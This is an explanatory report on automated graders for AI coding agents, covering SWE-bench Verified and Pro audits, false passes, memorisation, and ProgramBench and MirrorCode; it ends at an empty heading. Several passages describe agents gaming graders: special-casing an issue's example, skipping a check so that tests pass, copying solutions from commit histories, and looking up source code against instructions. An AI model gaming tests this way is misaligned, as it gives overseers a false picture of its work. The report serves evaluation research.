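# What automated graders can and cannot check in AI software engineering

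## What a coding grader does

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project. It reads and edits files, runs commands, reacts to the output, and then submits the changed code. A grader, which researchers also call a verifier, is the program, model or person that scores the finished work. Most coding graders are programs that run tests. A test is a few lines of code that call the software with a known input and compare the result with a known answer.

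People use the score in two ways. The average score over a fixed set of tasks is a benchmark result, the kind of figure that companies publish when they release a model. During training, the score is a reward, which the training procedure pushes the model to increase. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning (RL), and an RL environment consists of a task, a computer workspace and a grader. In both uses, the score replaces a judgement that nobody has time to make by hand. Tests leave much of software engineering unchecked. How much of it automated graders can check is an open question, and the answer changes as graders improve.

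### One task, from issue to score

In an invented example, an open-source Python library has a function, `parse_duration`, that turns text into seconds, so "90m" gives 5,400. The function stops reading at a space, so "1h 30m" gives 3,600 instead of 5,400. A user reports this in an issue, which is a public bug report or request. One of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes it accepts, writes a six-line fix and a new test. The maintainer submits both as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the project, and the project merges it.

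A benchmark builder can turn a project's history of resolved issues into coding tasks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected merged pull requests that resolve an issue and also change the project's test files. It split each one in two, using the code changes as the reference solution, or "gold patch", and the test changes as the grader. It then reset the repository (the project's files and their history) to its state before the fix. From about 93,000 pull requests in 12 Python projects, it kept 2,294 tasks.

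The agent gets the issue text and the old repository, but not the reference solution or the tests, which are therefore called hidden tests. It works inside a container, a sealed workspace with its own files and software. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training models on such tasks, describes a typical loop in which the agent issues a command, reads the output and issues another until it submits. In that account, the container has no network connection, so the agent cannot fetch the answer. In the invented case, the agent might find `parse_duration`, reproduce the wrong result of 3,600, change the loop, rerun the tests already in the project and stop.

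In Jimenez and colleagues' procedure, a script restores a clean copy of the old repository, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's edits and runs the test files. If the edits fail to apply even after an automatic repair, or the test run crashes, the score is 0. Otherwise, the script looks up two lists of tests.

*Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference solution is in place. The one here checks that "1h 30m" gives 5,400. Passing it is the evidence that the agent did what the issue asked. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the reference solution. Here they check that "90m" still gives 5,400 and that an empty string still raises an error. They catch regressions, which are things that worked before a change but not after it. The builders sort the tests by running them all twice, first without the reference solution and then with it, and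 they discard any task that has no fail-to-pass test.

The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, in a codebase of nearly 1,900 files. Often, only one test checks whether the requested change was made. More tests check for regressions, but the script runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, so damage elsewhere in the project doesn't change the score.

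An agent succeeds only if every test on both lists passes. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe for training software agents and name the natural alternative, the share of tests passed. Under that alternative, however, an agent that changes nothing would score 98% on the median task, because it would pass 51 of the 52 tests.

A benchmark averages the score with others to measure how good a model is, so grading errors make that measurement less accurate. In training, the model attempts the same task many times, and the procedure adjusts it to make whatever the high-scoring attempts did more likely, so the model learns from any grading errors. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the environment business for the research group Epoch AI, found that training is the main use. An employee of one supplier estimated that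 demand for training was 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks.

### False passes and false rejections

Suppose the agent repairs `parse_duration` by deleting every space before reading the text. "1h 30m" becomes "1h30m", the function returns 5,400, and all the hidden tests pass. But "1 30m", a typo that used to raise an error because the 1 has no unit, now becomes "130m", and the function returns 7,800 seconds. No test covers that input, so the result is a false pass, in which the grader accepts work that is wrong or unacceptable.

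Suppose the maintainer's pull request also made the function refuse a repeated unit, as in "1h 2h", and a hidden test checks for the exact message "duplicate unit". The issue never mentioned repeated units, so an agent that correctly fixes the reported bug will still fail, which is a false rejection.

With invented numbers for 100 attempts, the four possible outcomes look like this:

| | Grader passes it | Grader rejects it | Total |
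|---|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable work** | 36 (correct passes) | 4 (false rejections) | 40 |
| **Unacceptable work** | 12 (false passes) | 48 (correct rejections) | 60 |
| **Total** | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, define each error rate within its own row. The false pass rate is the chance that unacceptable work passes, here 12 out of 60, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the chance that acceptable work fails, here 4 out of 40, or 10%. If those two rates stay fixed, and *p* is the true share of acceptable work, the grader will report on average

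score = 0.20 + (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) × *p* = 0.20 + 0.70 × *p*

For the agent in the table, *p* is 0.40 but the reported score is 48%, so the score is too high. A weak agent with 10% acceptable work would score 27%, and two thirds of its passes would be false. A strong agent with 90% acceptable work would score only 83%. With these rates, the grader overstates the share of acceptable work when that share is below two thirds and understates it when it is above. The score alone therefore does not show whether it is too high or too low.

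Someone also has to decide what belongs in the "acceptable" row. Gupta and Joshi point out that the reward a designer intends is already a choice. One standard requires the code to behave as the issue asks. A stricter one requires the change to be mergeable, meaning that a maintainer would accept it without further substantial work. If a grader passes a clumsy, undocumented fix that behaves as the issue asks, the pass is correct under the first standard and false under the second. An error rate therefore means little unless its author states which standard was used.

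A failed test is firmer evidence than a passed one when every correct solution must pass the test. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that many checks test a necessary condition of correctness, not correctness itself. For example, any correct fix must return 5,400 for "1h 30m", but many wrong ones do too. This reasoning doesn't apply to the "duplicate unit" test, which a correct fix can fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that tests in a widely used benchmark often have the same flaw. Ideally, it says, tests verify the function fully, ignore unimportant implementation details and resist shortcuts.

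Builders screen for both errors before they use a task. The minimum check is to run the grader on the reference solution, which proves that a pass is possible. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this check for its training tasks, followed by a stricter review. Reviewers asked whether an agent could work out every tested requirement from what it was shown, which guards against false rejections, and whether a trivial or incomplete attempt could pass, which guards against false passes. Tasks that failed were discarded.

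### Kinds of grader

Tests are the most common grader, but there are others. Build checks confirm that the program compiles or installs. Formatting checks, run with a tool called a linter, enforce a project's rules for layout and style. Static analysis checks code without running it for faults such as mismatched data types or insecure patterns. A model judge is a language model that scores the work, usually against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted. A person can also review the change, as maintainers have long done.

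| Grader | What it covers | Cost and speed | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Behaviour on chosen inputs | Cheap once written; usually seconds to minutes | High, apart from tests that fail at random or on a different system |
| Build and formatting checks | Whether the code compiles and follows layout rules | Very cheap; usually seconds | Very high |
| Static analysis | Faults visible in the text of the code | Cheap; seconds to minutes | High for a fixed version of the tool |
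| Model judge | Whatever a rubric can describe | Dearer than running code; often minutes | Good with precise criteria, worse with vague ones |
| Human review | Whatever an expert notices | Most expensive; minutes to hours | Uncertain: reviewers differ and get tired |

Gupta and Joshi use "false positive" to mean bad work that earned a reward, but users of static analysis use it to mean an alarm about good code, which is a false rejection. False rejections are a familiar weakness of static analysis tools. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that users of Coverity, a commercial analyser, ignored the tool once more than 30% of its alarms were false.

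The last two rows of the table are less settled than the rest. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic's engineers, calls human graders the gold standard and says model judges are non-deterministic and need calibration against people. A model judge can still be very consistent on narrow criteria. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), one model graded the same 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict each time on 99.2% of rubric items. Agreement between different judge models was lower, at 0.74 to 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These results don't show that the verdicts were right, since a judge can repeat the same mistake five times. Human review is also unreliable for long agent runs. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that reading a whole run against a rubric of several pages was exhausting and error-prone. It also reports an impression, from informal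 trials, that a model judge agreed with the human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another. Because the trials were informal, this is mainly a reason to measure human agreement.

Graders also work in combination. In an example from Anthropic, an agent must fix a flaw that lets people log in with an empty password. Two specific tests have to pass, three static tools examine the code, a model judge applies a rubric for code quality, and a further check looks in the security log for the blocked attempt. Anthropic's engineers say that tests plus a quality rubric are the usual core, with other graders added only as needed. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks, instead leaves the final decision to a model judge. On 44 of the tasks, a script runs checks such as the project's own tests, a linter or a hidden test, and passes the output to the judge as evidence. The judge also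 reads the agent's record of work and runs the code itself before deciding. This lets the judge overrule a badly written test, but it also makes the final score depend on the judge.

### The rest of an engineer's work

The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0 Topics*, an outline of the society's reference work, divides software engineering into 18 areas of knowledge. Writing code, which it calls "construction", is one of them. Requirements, architecture, design, testing, operations, maintenance and security are separate areas.

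Fixing even the small bug in `parse_duration` involves most parts of an engineer's job. Someone has to find out what the user wants. The user may want "1 h 30 m" to work too, or may prefer a clear error to a guess. These wants are called customer intent, which includes what the request leaves unsaid. The engineer then chooses a design, such as patching the function or replacing it with a parser that the project already uses elsewhere. The engineer writes the code, adds tests that will catch the bug if it returns, and updates the documentation. A colleague reviews the change. For years afterward, other people have to read and change the function. Its maintainability is how easily they can do so, and technical debt is the extra work that a quick fix leaves for them.

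Hidden tests check the implementation directly, but little else. Gu and colleagues observe that many qualities people want from software, such as clean and idiomatic code, are hard to capture in unit tests (tests of one small piece of code). They also note that requests rarely state the trade-offs behind them, such as how much speed to give up for readability. *Research Update*, from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives a checklist for a mergeable change: working core functionality, adequate tests, documentation, correct formatting and types, and general code quality. A linter can check much of the formatting. Documentation is harder to check because it is free prose, and it is difficult to write a test for clarity.

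The underlying difficulty is that checking an output requires an independent way to know the right answer. Testers have long called this the oracle problem. A reference solution provides the answer for behaviour, because a maintainer already decided what `parse_duration` should return. A design choice may have several good answers and no record of why the maintainer chose one of them. Evidence of how easy the code is to maintain does not yet exist when the agent stops work.

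### What training needs from a score

For training, a task counts as automatically gradable only if a program can score it repeatably and with few resources. The score must also closely track what people want, and continue to do so after a model has been trained to raise it.

Grading has to be cheap because there is so much of it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task in a training run and five uses of the task over its life, which makes 320 attempts to grade. Mechanize sells environments and has an interest in how much customers spend on them, but the count does not depend on that. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each attempt would need 160 hours for one task. With tests, most of the expense is in creating the task. Barber and Denain heard that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and each grading after that costs little.

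A repeatable score gives the same work the same result. Without repeatability, a test that fails at random may cause the procedure to favour one attempt over another. Repeatability is also the easiest condition to meet without grading well, since a grader that accepts everything is perfectly repeatable.

How closely a grader matches what people want is measured by two error rates, how often it passes bad solutions and how often it fails good ones, as judged against a stated standard. Pass-or-fail scoring also hides differences in quality among the solutions that pass. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, while some make better engineering trade-offs. An all-or-nothing reward gives them all the same score, so it doesn't train a model to prefer the better design.

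These conditions overlap with a well-known list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, where Wei argues that AI training succeeds on a task to the extent that the task has an objective truth, fast checking, checking at scale, low noise and a continuous reward that can rank solutions. Low noise means that the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible. The list does not separately require the check to keep doing so while a model trains against it.

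That requirement is the hardest to test in advance. The issue about `parse_duration` contains the example "1h 30m", so an agent could add a line that returns 5,400 for exactly that text and leave the bug alone. If one attempt in 200 did this, an audit of the grader would record a negligible number of false passes. But training makes passing behaviour more common, and a model may learn to special-case an issue's example more easily than it learns to fix bugs. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which a model cannot learn to trigger, from systematic ones, which it sometimes can. They also note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, while a model's outputs keep changing during training. To find out whether a score still means what it did, builders have to inspect the trained model's passing solutions, which restores some of the human labour that the grader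 had saved.

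## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: tests taken from past code changes

Even tests that check only how code behaves make many grading mistakes. Researchers found this in two widely used coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which take their tests from changes that developers made to real projects.

### How a past change becomes a task

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove unfair tasks from the original SWE-bench. Some tests checked details that the issue never mentioned, and some issues were too vague. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* adds that workspaces were sometimes so hard to set up that tests failed whatever the agent did. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Most are small repairs. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the reviewers thought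 an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them within an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django.

Scale AI, a data company, built SWE-bench Pro from larger changes. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe comparing two consecutive commits (saved versions of a project), from before and after a change. They split the differences into hidden tests and a reference solution, as SWE-bench does. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. Reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files.

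Scale AI tried to prevent false rejections in SWE-bench Pro by having people rewrite each task description and add a list of requirements based on the tests. Where the tests call a function or class by name, the description gives that name. Reviewers also dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad. The added details make the grading fairer but leave the agent less to work out. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark measures how well a model implements a change once it has the details, not how well it resolves ambiguity.

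Tests from a past change make a poor general standard because maintainers write them to check code they already know, which a colleague will usually read too. Within the project, it is reasonable for a test to call a helper function by name, because the helper exists. The test may also cover everything in the pull request, including fixes for other issues, and it may try only one or two inputs, because the reviewer can see how the code handles the rest. A benchmark, however, applies the same test to code by an agent that has never seen the pull request, and no reviewer reads the result. The test can then reject correct code that names the helper differently or leaves out the other fixes, and it can pass code that fails on untested inputs.

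### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI published the audit on 23 February 2026, reporting serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

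| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require particular implementation details | 35.5% | about 49 |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour missing from the description | 18.8% | about 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | about 7 |
| **All faults** | **59.4%** | **about 82** |

The 82 tasks are 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI audited and 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, though some reports treated 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI had deliberately picked tasks on which a strong model was failing. Nobody audited the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests must accept at least one solution that a model can find, but they may also accept wrong solutions.

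Task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. Given the hint `a: str`, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String". The maintainers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by that name, which appears nowhere in the user's report. An agent that produced correct diagrams without a function of that name would fail, because Python would stop with an import error while loading the test file, before any test checked a diagram.

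The tests for sympy-18199 cover more than the task description does. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The reported bug is that the function misses *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, when *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, 0 is a correct answer because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0. The original pull request fixed this issue and two others, and also made the function work when *p* is not a prime number. Its tests cover all three issues, but the task description contains only the one about zero. OpenAI saw models fix the missing zero correctly but fail the tests for the other changes.

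### Memorised solutions

An agent has to guess the name `get_annotation` unless its model learned it in training. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, which AI companies use as training data. A model may therefore have been trained on the maintainers' solution, a problem called contamination. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. So a model can pass a narrow or wide test because it memorized a project's history, while an equally capable model without that memory fails.

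To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a bug in Django's username check and the change that fixed it. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

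Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much familiarity adds to a score. They first showed models the task descriptions piece by piece, without the code, and looked for details the models had not yet been given. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual fix or tests. The researchers then disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting passages near the bug, without changing what the code did. The four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, with GPT-5.4-mini dropping from 46.8% to 35.6%.

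Renaming had the largest effect, but it may have made the code harder to understand for any reader. In one example, Django's `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, which is a worse name for a set of query results. To test whether this explained the drop, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 17.3%, or 19 tasks, both with and without the disguise, which supports memory as the explanation. However, the same proportional drop as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so the comparison could easily miss a smaller effect.

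Memorisation also makes faulty tasks harder to find. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was faulty. They inspected 40 of the tasks that all five leading agents had failed, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated. This search misses invalid tasks that most agents pass from memory, which may partly explain why their estimate was lower than OpenAI's later count.

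### Wrong code that passes

OpenAI's February audit started from failures, so it was a poor way to find false passes. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took passing solutions from three agents and ran each project's complete set of tests on them, not only the test files changed in the pull request. They found that 7.8% of these solutions failed. This fault is easy to fix, since the missing tests already exist.

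They then had a language model write tests that would give different results on an agent's solution and on the reference solution. It produced such tests for 29.6% of the passing solutions. But different behaviour isn't always wrong. When the researchers inspected 77 of these solutions, they were certain that 28.6% were incorrect. They estimated that false passes had raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

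One of the incorrect solutions was for sympy-22714. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but with automatic evaluation switched off it also rejected whole-number coordinates. The maintainers corrected the check. An agent called CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Whole numbers then worked and the hidden tests passed, but SymPy would also accept imaginary coordinates in that case.

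*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps by generating extra tests. One task, seaborn-3010, concerns a function in a charting library that fits a curve to *x* and *y* values, some of which may be missing. The original test removed values from both lists. One agent's code handled that but stopped with an error when only *x* had a gap. *UTBoost* also found mistakes in the script that reads the test results. The script looked for test names in the printed log and sometimes read a line of description as a name, so it missed the real test. Across SWE-bench Verified and a smaller set called SWE-bench Lite, the new tests and a corrected script exposed 345 wrong solutions that had counted as passes.

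In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered the reference solutions, mostly with a language model, to create wrong solutions that still passed every test. They found at least one for 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). This figure doesn't measure how often agents' passes are false, because the language model was given the tests and used to write wrong solutions that would pass them. In the 77 tasks that the researchers inspected, wrong solutions passed most often because the tests tried too few inputs (56%). Other tests skipped some of the paths through the new code (20%), checked the output too loosely (17%) or ran in an unrealistically clean environment (8%).

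Agents also leave such gaps unintentionally. In django-11276, the function `escape()` changes how it encodes special characters for a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, has to undo that encoding before it turns web addresses into links. The maintainers updated both functions, but the agent Trae updated only `escape()`, and the hidden test didn't cover links. After Li and colleagues added tests to 211 tasks, the ten leading agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. The researchers examined 66 of the newly rejected solutions and judged them wrong, except for one ambiguous case.

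The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lowered scores much more, rejecting 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing solutions from 30 agents, or 19.8%. The score for Trae, running on the Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under these tests, but only to 72.4% under Li and colleagues' tests. Both groups found that the original score was too high, but their corrected scores differ by about ten points.

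Part of the difference may come from new tests that were too narrow. SWE-ABS checked all 500 tasks by hand and found that its tests for 53 of them enforced details of the reference solution. It corrected those tests before reporting the 19.8%. Without those 53 tasks, the rejected share is 15.2%. The automated work costs about $5 for each task whose new tests caught a wrong solution, not counting the hours people spend checking the tests.

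### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro's longer tasks and added requirements did not solve these problems. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with the help of the model Claude. The most common fault was tests that checked too little. One task asked for users to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. Another task had an incorrect test. In the project flipt, the operator "is not one of" had a bug that made it behave exactly like "is one of". The benchmark had copied the tests from before the maintainers noticed the bug, so an agent that implemented the operator correctly would fail.

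In May 2026, the company Datacurve reported that SWE-bench Pro's graders had 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* gives the figures as 8.5% of wrong solutions accepted and 24% of correct ones rejected. According to the article, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and used a model to judge whether each solution worked. That model could have been wrong too, and Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, DeepSWE.

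Those rates also may not apply to every model. If graders rejected 24% of correct solutions, even a perfect agent would score only 76%, but by July the best score on the public tasks was 80.3%. Thirty tasks are a small sample, and the judge may have accepted some wrong solutions. Memory may also have helped the strongest models pass narrow tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after it found models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

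OpenAI then audited the benchmark it had recommended. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the result to 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter read the task descriptions, tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process marked 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and marked 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

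It sorted the faults into four main kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** require details that the task description doesn't give. OpenAI had earlier called these narrow tests.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. OpenAI had earlier described this fault as wide tests.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
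- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. Engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline. Both figures could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

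### What better tests can fix

DeepSWE is one attempt at such a benchmark. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks were written from scratch and never submitted to the projects concerned, so no public solution existed for a model to memorise. Its graders were written by hand to check what the software does rather than how the code is written. In Datacurve's own audit, these graders accepted 0.3% of wrong solutions and rejected 1.1% of correct ones. If independent auditors find similar rates, most of the faults in SWE-bench Pro's tests were avoidable.

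Existing benchmarks can also improve by running a project's full set of tests, trying more inputs and not calling functions that the description doesn't name. Narrow tests are harder to remove automatically. Li and colleagues rewrote each reference solution in equivalent ways, for example by renaming variables, and discarded any new test that then failed. This check and a language model's screening removed 23% of their candidates. But a rewritten reference solution still has the same design, so a test that rejects a different valid design could survive. Another benchmark, FrontierCode, uses a model to adapt the tests to fit a valid solution.

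Better tests of behaviour still don't show whether maintainers would merge the code, which METR has asked maintainers directly. More tests also can't settle which behaviour is correct when the request leaves it open. In django-10973, the task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference solution converts the password to text first. The original test used only a text password, and 25 agents' solutions passed without the conversion. SWE-ABS added a test with a password that wasn't text and counted all 25 as wrong, but its summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords. The 25 rejections are correct if Django should accept them; otherwise, the new test is too wide and rejects those solutions wrongly.

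## ProgramBench, MirrorCode and CodeMidas: an existing program as the answer key

The request in django-10973 didn't specify whether Django should accept a password that isn't text. When the task is to copy a working program, anyone can answer such a question by running the original and checking its output. A language model can generate thousands of inputs, and the original's outputs are the right answers, which solves the oracle problem for that program. Nobody has to grade by hand, so a task can cover a whole program instead of a six-line fix.

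### How ProgramBench builds and checks a task

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to rebuild 200 open-source programs from scratch. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The median original has 8,635 lines of code, and the largest has 2.7 million. The agent gets the documentation and the compiled program, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. It can run the program with any input, but file permissions stop it from reading the instructions, and its container has no internet connection. The agent must write source code, in any programming language, and a build script that together produce a program with the same behaviour.

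Another agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, prepares each task. It first compiles the project's source code and records the commands that worked. It then writes the tests, and finally removes everything that reveals how the program works internally, leaving only instructions for users. The researchers then copy the compiled program into a fresh container. In an earlier version they cleaned up the old container instead, but this often missed caches and build files that revealed the source. They capped each of the agent's three jobs at $3, or $9 for a whole task.

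The agent that writes the tests can read the original source code. It runs the original program on many inputs and turns what it observes into tests. These may check the printed text, the files created or the exit code (a number that signals success or failure). For the compression tool zstd, one test compresses random data, changes one byte of the result and checks that the tool detects the damage. The agent also reuses suitable tests from the project, which make up about a fifth of the total. It measures which lines of the original source the tests run and writes more tests to reach the lines they miss.

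Some of these tests check too little. If a test asks for the help text and checks only that the program exits normally, almost any program will pass. An automatic checker flags such tests, and the agent revises them. The researchers then run the tests several times on the original program and discard any that don't pass every time, along with any that a dummy program can pass. They kept 248,853 tests, a median of 770 per program.

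In a sample of 100 programs, the generated tests ran 79.7% of the original's lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. For the 12 projects that already had tests of the whole program, the generated tests ran 62.2% and the developers' tests 66.1%. Flagging weak tests reduced the share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%, before the final removal. Neither measure shows how often a faulty program would pass, because a test can run a line without checking its result, and a serious but faulty attempt is harder to catch than a dummy.

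The design prevents the narrow tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Every test runs the program from outside, so none can require an internal function with a particular name. Hidden requirements are also less of a problem, because the agent can discover any tested behaviour by running the original program. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option.

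They also treated every repeatable detail of the original's output as part of the specification, because several rounds of review had convinced them that separating meaningful behaviour from accidents of implementation was too subjective to do at scale. An agent that corrects a bug in the original may therefore lose points for it. This is fair if the customer wants an exact replacement, but it is a false rejection if the customer wants a better program.

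Tests of behaviour also can't detect copying, since a downloaded copy of the original source would pass them all. In a trial with internet access, Yang and colleagues told agents not to look up the source and had nine model judges read the record of each attempt. A majority of the judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the four models, mostly for looking up source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks. For example, they split five to four over an agent that had read the source of other libraries that the original program used. The researchers decided that blocking the internet was more reliable than detecting cheating.

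### Scores on ProgramBench

An agent solves a ProgramBench task only if its program passes every test. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, none of nine models had solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Within a week, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reported the first success. GPT 5.5 solved the same task at two reasoning-effort settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. A grader that compared source code with the original would probably have rejected at least one of these programs.

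Later scores are higher, but they are hard to compare. An index of model scores by AnotherWrapper (2026) showed Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 tied for first at 87.6% on 1 September. The highest score on the *ProgramBench* leaderboard from Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, is 4.3% on a 100-task version. Differences between models alone can't explain so large a gap, so the two sites probably measure different things, such as the share of tests passed and the share of programs that pass every test. A program that passes 95% of 770 tests still fails about 38, so a model could score very well on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

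### MirrorCode and the 16,000-line program

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is a smaller benchmark of the same kind, developed with METR. It has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for cryptography and biology. As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. The agent also gets about two thirds of the tests and can run its own program against them any number of times.

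The remaining third of the tests, on average, are hidden. Epoch AI points out that if agents could see every test, they could store the expected outputs in a table and look them up. To pass a test, the new program's output must match the original's character for character. Submissions are graded in a separate container without the original program, so they can't run it. Epoch AI also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded against the current setup.

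| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests per program | Median of 770 | Hundreds to thousands |
| Hidden tests | All | About a third |
| Time limit per attempt | 6 hours | 7 days on the public leaderboard |
| Tasks fully solved by the best model at launch | 0% | 56% |

One of MirrorCode's targets is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. MirrorCode requires every test to pass, so the task still counts as unsolved, though Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect. On one of the largest targets, a single attempt ran for 19 days without human help and cost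 $2,600.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 also had the highest overall score, 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed that score on 27 June, when only three models had results. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.7 on ProgramBench, so the 56% is probably out of date.

Opus 4.7 led both benchmarks at launch, but its results on them were very different. Some ProgramBench targets are far larger, and the agent gets no tests to practise on. Effort probably matters too, as Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task, a small fraction of what it spent on gotree. Agents rarely ran out of time on ProgramBench. In 98% of all attempts they chose to submit, even though their programs still had faults.

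As with SWE-bench Verified, models could be scoring higher on both benchmarks because they remember the original programs, which are public. Epoch AI screened its targets for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memory can't explain most of the results, though it may have helped. Yang and colleagues tried requiring models to use a different programming language from the original's, which makes it harder to recite remembered code. The scores of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 fell, but those of all three GPT models rose.

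### What the copies look like inside

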